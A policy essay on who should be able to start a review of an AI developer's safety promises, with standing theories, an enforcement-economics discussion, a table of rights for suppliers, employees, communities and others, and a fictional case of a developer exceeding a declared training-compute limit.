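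The interest-based position gives standing to anyone with an interest that the rules define in advance, such as living near a data centre. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Between Niti and Nyaya*. They distinguish an agency's duty from a right that an affected person can invoke, and they ask four questions about any set of rules: who is affected, what harm the rules track, where a person can complain, and who can correct the problem. They found that a North Carolina state framework tells agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but also says that it creates no enforceable right, so a person whom an agency forgets to notify has no right to invoke.

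Their study concerns a government's own use of AI, but developers' promises have a similar gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that EU citizens have no private right to sue under the AI Act and can see little information about the models, which leaves enforcement almost entirely to public authorities. There is precedent for giving affected people a formal role. *Private Enforcement in Administrative Courts* looks at more than 80 American administrative courts and finds that agencies rarely enforce the law on their own. Private parties may be able to file complaints or trigger investigations, and they can contribute knowledge that officials lack.

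Under the evidence-based position, the right to start a review depends on what evidence people have rather than who they are. This approach has old precedents. Winter (1987) describes lawsuits in which people could assert public rights without a personal injury. In 1875, for example, the US Supreme Court let two merchants enforce a legal duty of the Union Pacific railway, over the company's objection that they had no special interest in it. Federal courts have since become much stricter, but a review office isn't a court, so Congress could let anyone with credible evidence request a review there. If the office refused, they would still need an injury to challenge the refusal in federal court.

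The main worry about open access is obstruction. *Private Enforcement at the Founding and Article II* reports that opponents of housing, green energy and public transport projects have used a federal environmental law and more than 700 state private rights of action against these projects. One compromise is to let officials review each case first. Under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the US government, someone with evidence gives it to the Department of Justice, which has 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the person can continue alone. In *Agencies as litigation gatekeepers*, Engstrom sees benefits in letting agencies filter private lawsuits but doubts that they would always be able or willing to do it well.

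### Why there can be too many reviews and too few

*The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive* (Shavell, 1997) gives the standard economic explanation of why people bring the wrong number of lawsuits. Someone deciding whether to sue ignores the legal costs a lawsuit would impose on others, which leads to too many lawsuits. They also ignore how the lawsuit might make others more careful in future, which leads to too few.

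People would file some wasteful requests for review and fail to file some useful ones. A business customer might spend $50,000 on a request in the hope of a $200,000 discount, even though the developer and the reviewer would spend $1 million on it and learn nothing useful. A resident might not spend $20,000 on a request that would prevent $10 million of harm, because if a million people shared that harm equally, her share would be only $10. Under narrow standing, only the customer could file. Open standing would let the resident file too, but she still wouldn't unless filing cost much less.

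Paying people to expose violations might help. *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (Polinsky, 1979) describes an earlier debate about letting whoever reports a violation keep the fine. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler thought this could work as well as the best public enforcement. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, expected it to produce too much enforcement. A government can raise a fine and check less often without weakening deterrence, but a higher fine would attract more private enforcers and so increase checking.

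Polinsky showed that private enforcers tend to do too little when violations are very harmful, because they have to cover their costs from fines. Suppose spending $5 million a year on monitoring would prevent all but two violations a year, each carrying a $1 million fine. A private monitor would lose $3 million a year, so it would monitor less, even if the extra violations cost the public billions. A public office could accept the loss. This is a strong argument for publicly funding reviews of dangerous models. It doesn't justify letting only officials request them, because someone requesting a review may only need to pass on what they already know.

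In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) also bases the choice of enforcer largely on who already has the information. The victim of a broken contract knows about the breach and who committed it, so paying officials to find out would be wasteful. Most people can't enter a nuclear power plant or judge its design, so public inspectors have to. By the same reasoning, a supplier should pursue an unpaid bill, while a public body should check a test for dangerous capabilities. Shavell points out that witnesses who aren't victims have less reason to come forward, and that offering them money can attract false reports if nobody can verify what they say.

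Shavell also gives a reason not to wait for an injury. To adapt one of his examples, suppose that skipping a safety test saves a developer $50 million and has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. If the developer pays only after harm occurs, the expected penalty can't match the saving unless the developer has at least $500 million in assets. A fine that is sure to be imposed for skipping the test could deter a developer with little more than $50 million. The largest developers have far more than $500 million, but a catastrophe could cost far more than they could pay.

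### Five tests for giving someone a right

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about each possible holder of a right:

- What can it find out without special effort?
- What would it lose if someone broke the commitment?
- Would it gain from a false alarm, or from staying silent?
- Can it keep secrets?
- If it did nothing, would anyone else act?

The rules could give different rights to different parties. An employee who already has evidence needs a way to escalate it, but may not need access to more documents. A company that would lose a lot from a mistaken finding has a good case for a right to appeal it. A campaign group that can't promise to keep secrets could receive answers to narrow questions instead of files.

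A competitor may recognise a problem quickly but may also gain from a false alarm, so it should be able to give evidence to a reviewer but not to receive any or request a pause. The last test matters most when a harm is spread thinly across many people. If nobody else would act, it may be worth letting a party start a review even if it doesn't fully meet the other tests.

### One way to divide the rights

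The table gives one defensible allocation. It assumes a public review office that screens requests and makes findings, a regulator that decides how to respond to those findings, and a separate appeals panel. "Specific evidence" means a document or first-hand observation that points to a particular promise that someone has broken or is about to break.

The letters mark disputed cells. N means the right would be refused or reduced under the narrow position, and I means the same under the interest-based position. E means that under the evidence-based position, a test of the evidence alone would replace the condition.

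| Holder | Demand for evidence | Escalation | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute suppliers and business customers | May see delivery, payment and security records if their contract covers them. They can spot a breach early. | May send the office specific evidence of a broken model promise, despite confidentiality clauses. Nobody else may have seen it. (N) | May appeal findings about their own contract within 14 days. They bear the loss. |
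| Lenders | May send in an engineer if they hold 10% of the loan and pay when nothing is wrong. Other lenders may prefer not to look. | May send specific evidence if they disclose what a pause would cost them. They see accounts that outsiders don't. (N) | May appeal findings about their loan's covenants, at their own cost. An error could cost them money. |
| Shareholders and donors | May see board records, or reports promised in a gift agreement, for a proper purpose. Their money is at stake. | May send specific evidence if they disclose any stake in compute sales or a competitor. Some profit from silence. (N) | May appeal a refusal of their own request, once. The office may overlook good evidence. (N) |
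| Auditors and evaluators | May see any record within the audit's scope, including compute records, if they keep it confidential. They know how to interpret it. | Must report a missing test, or a serious finding left unresolved for 30 days. A duty makes silence harder to sell. | May appeal an early end to the audit if they have reported a problem. Developers could otherwise silence them by dismissing them. |
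| Employees of developers and suppliers | May learn the result of their own report if they keep it confidential. Feedback encourages reporting. | May report specific evidence in confidence, and the office may adopt it. They see a lot but may fear for their jobs. (N, I) | May have the reasons for a refusal checked, once. A busy office makes mistakes. (N, I) |
| Public authorities | May demand any relevant record if they name the suspected breach. They can compel answers and protect secrets. | May open a review themselves, but must answer specific evidence within 14 days. They could otherwise ignore it. (N) | May appeal a ruling against their order within 14 days. They act for people who can't. |
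| Affected communities | May see noise, water, power and permit records if two residents describe a local harm. They live with it. (N, E) | May go to the office if the company hasn't fixed the problem in three weeks. Regulators may be slow. (N, E) | May appeal findings and refusals about that harm within 14 days. A mistake affects their homes. (N) |
| Public-interest groups | May ask whether and when a promised test took place if they disclose their funders. The answer reveals few secrets. (N, I, E) | May send specific evidence about a named promise. Often nobody else will speak for people who each lose a little. (N, I) | May have the reasons for a refusal checked, once. They have no other way to correct an error. (N, I) |

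The developer under review has the most to lose from a mistaken order, so it would get a fuller appeal than any party in the table, including a ruling within two days on any pause.

The rights of employees and public-interest groups are the most disputed. Removing those rights would make the system cheaper to run, but the office could then get evidence of a skipped test only from auditors, from officials who can't easily see inside the developer, or from companies and investors that often profit from the developer's growth.

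In the table, auditors must report directly, which goes further than one provision of a bipartisan federal bill. Under that provision, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, government-licensed auditors would look for critical safety incidents, and a developer would have to report any potential hazard they found or face a penalty of $1 million per violation. The table adds direct reporting because a developer that kept quiet might otherwise escape both the review and the penalty.

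### Safeguards and what they cost

A weak request should normally fail, which already discourages people from making one. Khanna (2002), in *Toward a Functional Understanding of Standing*, treats every other safeguard as a supplement, useful when reviewers make mistakes or when people gain from a request that fails. Khanna points out that penalties tend to be more accurate than rules on standing, because they usually come later, when more is known about the case. But a $1 million penalty wouldn't deter a competitor that stood to earn $50 million from a rival's delay. Barring that competitor from requesting a pause would be safer.

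Evidence thresholds screen out guesses but favour insiders. An engineer can supply a log, while an equally worried resident may have only a newspaper article. That is a reason to let outsiders ask narrow questions before they have much evidence.

Requiring joint requests reduces the influence of one person with a grudge, but it can also keep a problem from being reported when few people know about it. Suppose three employees know about a skipped test, and each independently has a 30% chance of being willing to report it. There is a 66% chance that at least one will be willing, but a 22% chance that at least two will. Joint requests therefore make more sense for data centre noise, which many neighbours can hear, than for a secret training run.

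If initiators disclose their interests, the office can better judge their requests without excluding anyone. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and the same rule could apply to initiators. Some donors to a campaign group might fear retaliation, so the group could disclose their names only to the office.

Fees and bonds discourage frivolous requests, but they also discourage poor people with good cases. A $500 filing fee would be a burden for many families but not for a cloud company. A bond (money the initiator forfeits if it loses) makes more sense for pauses. If a 10-day pause would cost a developer $20 million, a bond set at 10% of that would be $2 million. A large supplier could afford that but two residents couldn't, so the office should be able to waive the bond when the evidence is strong.

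Confidential handling protects both trade secrets and frightened witnesses. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an auditing team see the most sensitive material, at the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. But the public then has to trust people who can't show their evidence. The developer may struggle to answer an accusation if it can't see the source, so it should at least get a summary and a chance to correct factual errors.

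Deadlines stop a gatekeeper from delaying a request indefinitely, but a rushed office may dismiss requests it doesn't understand. The 14 days in the table would also be too long if a developer could irreversibly break its promise before then. If the evidence suggests this could happen, the office should decide within three days, and the panel should have the same limit if the initiator appeals. Initiators would be tempted to call every case urgent, so the office would need to be strict about which cases get the shorter deadline.

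Penalties for abuse should apply only to people who knew their evidence was false or misleading. If they also applied to honest mistakes, employees would probably be the first to stop reporting. A developer that lies to the office or destroys records should face larger penalties, since doing so could easily damage a review more than a false complaint would.

All of these safeguards depend on good records. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that organisations need to decide in advance what to record about their technical systems and the people who make decisions about those systems. They warn that staff may leave out something important without realising a reviewer will need it. Keeping more records costs money and can create privacy risks, so the rules should specify which records a promise requires.

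### A larger training run than the developer declared

Suppose Halden, a fictional AI developer, rents 30,000 chips from Northbank, a fictional supplier. The five-year contract is take-or-pay and costs $90 million a month, or $5.4 billion in total. Halden has publicly promised not to train a stronger model until its safeguards pass a test of whether people can misuse its models. It defines a stronger model as one that takes more than 600,000 chip-days to train (a chip-day is one chip working for one day). It has declared a training run of 5,000 chips for 40 days, or 200,000 chip-days.

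On the morning of Day 1, an engineer at Northbank sees that 20,000 chips have been exchanging data in a regular pattern for ten days, which looks like one very large run. If it is, Halden has already used 200,000 chip-days and will reach its limit at the end of Day 20. But Halden might instead be running four separate jobs of 5,000 chips each, all well below the limit. Northbank's contract doesn't let it look at Halden's data, so settling the question would require Halden's job records.

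Under the narrow position, the engineer tells her manager, and Northbank decides what to do. By Day 4, its lawyers have found that the contract doesn't limit the size of a run, so Northbank has no breach to complain about. It could still alert the regulator, and it would be paid in full during a pause, but it might not do so because upsetting Halden could cost it another $5.4 billion contract.

If Northbank alerts the regulator on Day 5, the regulator can demand the job records but doesn't have to. If it acts that day and gives Halden five days to answer, it will have the records on Day 10, in good time to order a stop. If it takes three weeks to open the file, it will start on Day 26, six days after Halden passes the limit. Nothing pauses in the meantime, and the engineer can't make Northbank or the regulator act.

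Under the interest-based position, the engineer still can't start a review herself, because a larger run doesn't harm her any more than it harms everyone else. She needs someone with a recognised interest to start it, such as a hospital whose contract requires Halden to keep its safety promises. But she would have to give the hospital Northbank's confidential data and could lose her job for it, a risk many people wouldn't take.

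Suppose she takes the risk and the hospital requests a review on Day 7. Halden objects that the hospital uses only an older model and hasn't been harmed. The office takes until Day 14 to decide that the hospital qualifies, then demands the job records by Day 19. That leaves one day to read them and order a stop. The hospital could have asked for a pause while it waited, but the office couldn't have considered that until it settled standing. Rules that listed customers with such contracts as interested parties would have saved a week.

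Under the evidence-based position, the engineer can go straight to the office on Day 1. Her network readings are specific enough for the office to demand records on Day 3, and Halden has until Day 8 to answer. Nothing pauses unless the office finds her evidence strong enough to justify the disruption. Halden might reply with 40 million lines of logs, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information can hide what matters. The office would do better to ask how many jobs Halden is running, and how many chips and chip-days each has used.

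The office could also be swamped. If the story leaked, thousands of people might send in copies of the same report, but the office could merge them. A competitor that filed 50 separate complaints about Halden's other runs would be harder to deal with. At six hours each, those complaints would take one analyst seven and a half weeks.

Under the table's rules, the engineer reports in confidence on Day 1 and the office treats the case as urgent. It adopts her concern on Day 4 and asks Halden the same narrow questions, with answers due on Day 9. If Halden shows it is running four separate jobs, the office closes the case and tells the engineer. Halden loses some staff time but no computing time, and the engineer faces no penalty for an honest mistake.

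If Halden admits that this is one run, the run has used about 380,000 chip-days by the end of Day 9, and Halden hasn't yet broken its promise about stronger models. So the regulator doesn't need to stop the run immediately. It can order Halden to stop at 600,000 chip-days unless its safeguards pass the test first. Halden can appeal while the run continues and use the remaining 11 days to do the test.

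Suppose Halden loses its appeal and its safeguards don't pass until Day 30. The run stops at the end of Day 20 and resumes on Day 31. At $100 per chip per day, the ten-day pause wastes $20 million on 20,000 chips unless Halden can use them for something else. But Halden would have faced the same cost if it had kept its promise without a review.

The process could still stall if the office turned the engineer away on Day 4. She could appeal the same day, and the panel would have until Day 7 to check the office's reasons. If it found them inadequate, the office would have to decide again by Day 10, and Halden's answers would be due by Day 15, five days before the limit.

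A false answer from Halden would be harder to deal with. The office could compare it with Northbank's network readings and send an auditor to inspect the original job records, but these checks might take longer than the time remaining. The regulator should therefore be able to hold the run at the limit until the auditor finishes.
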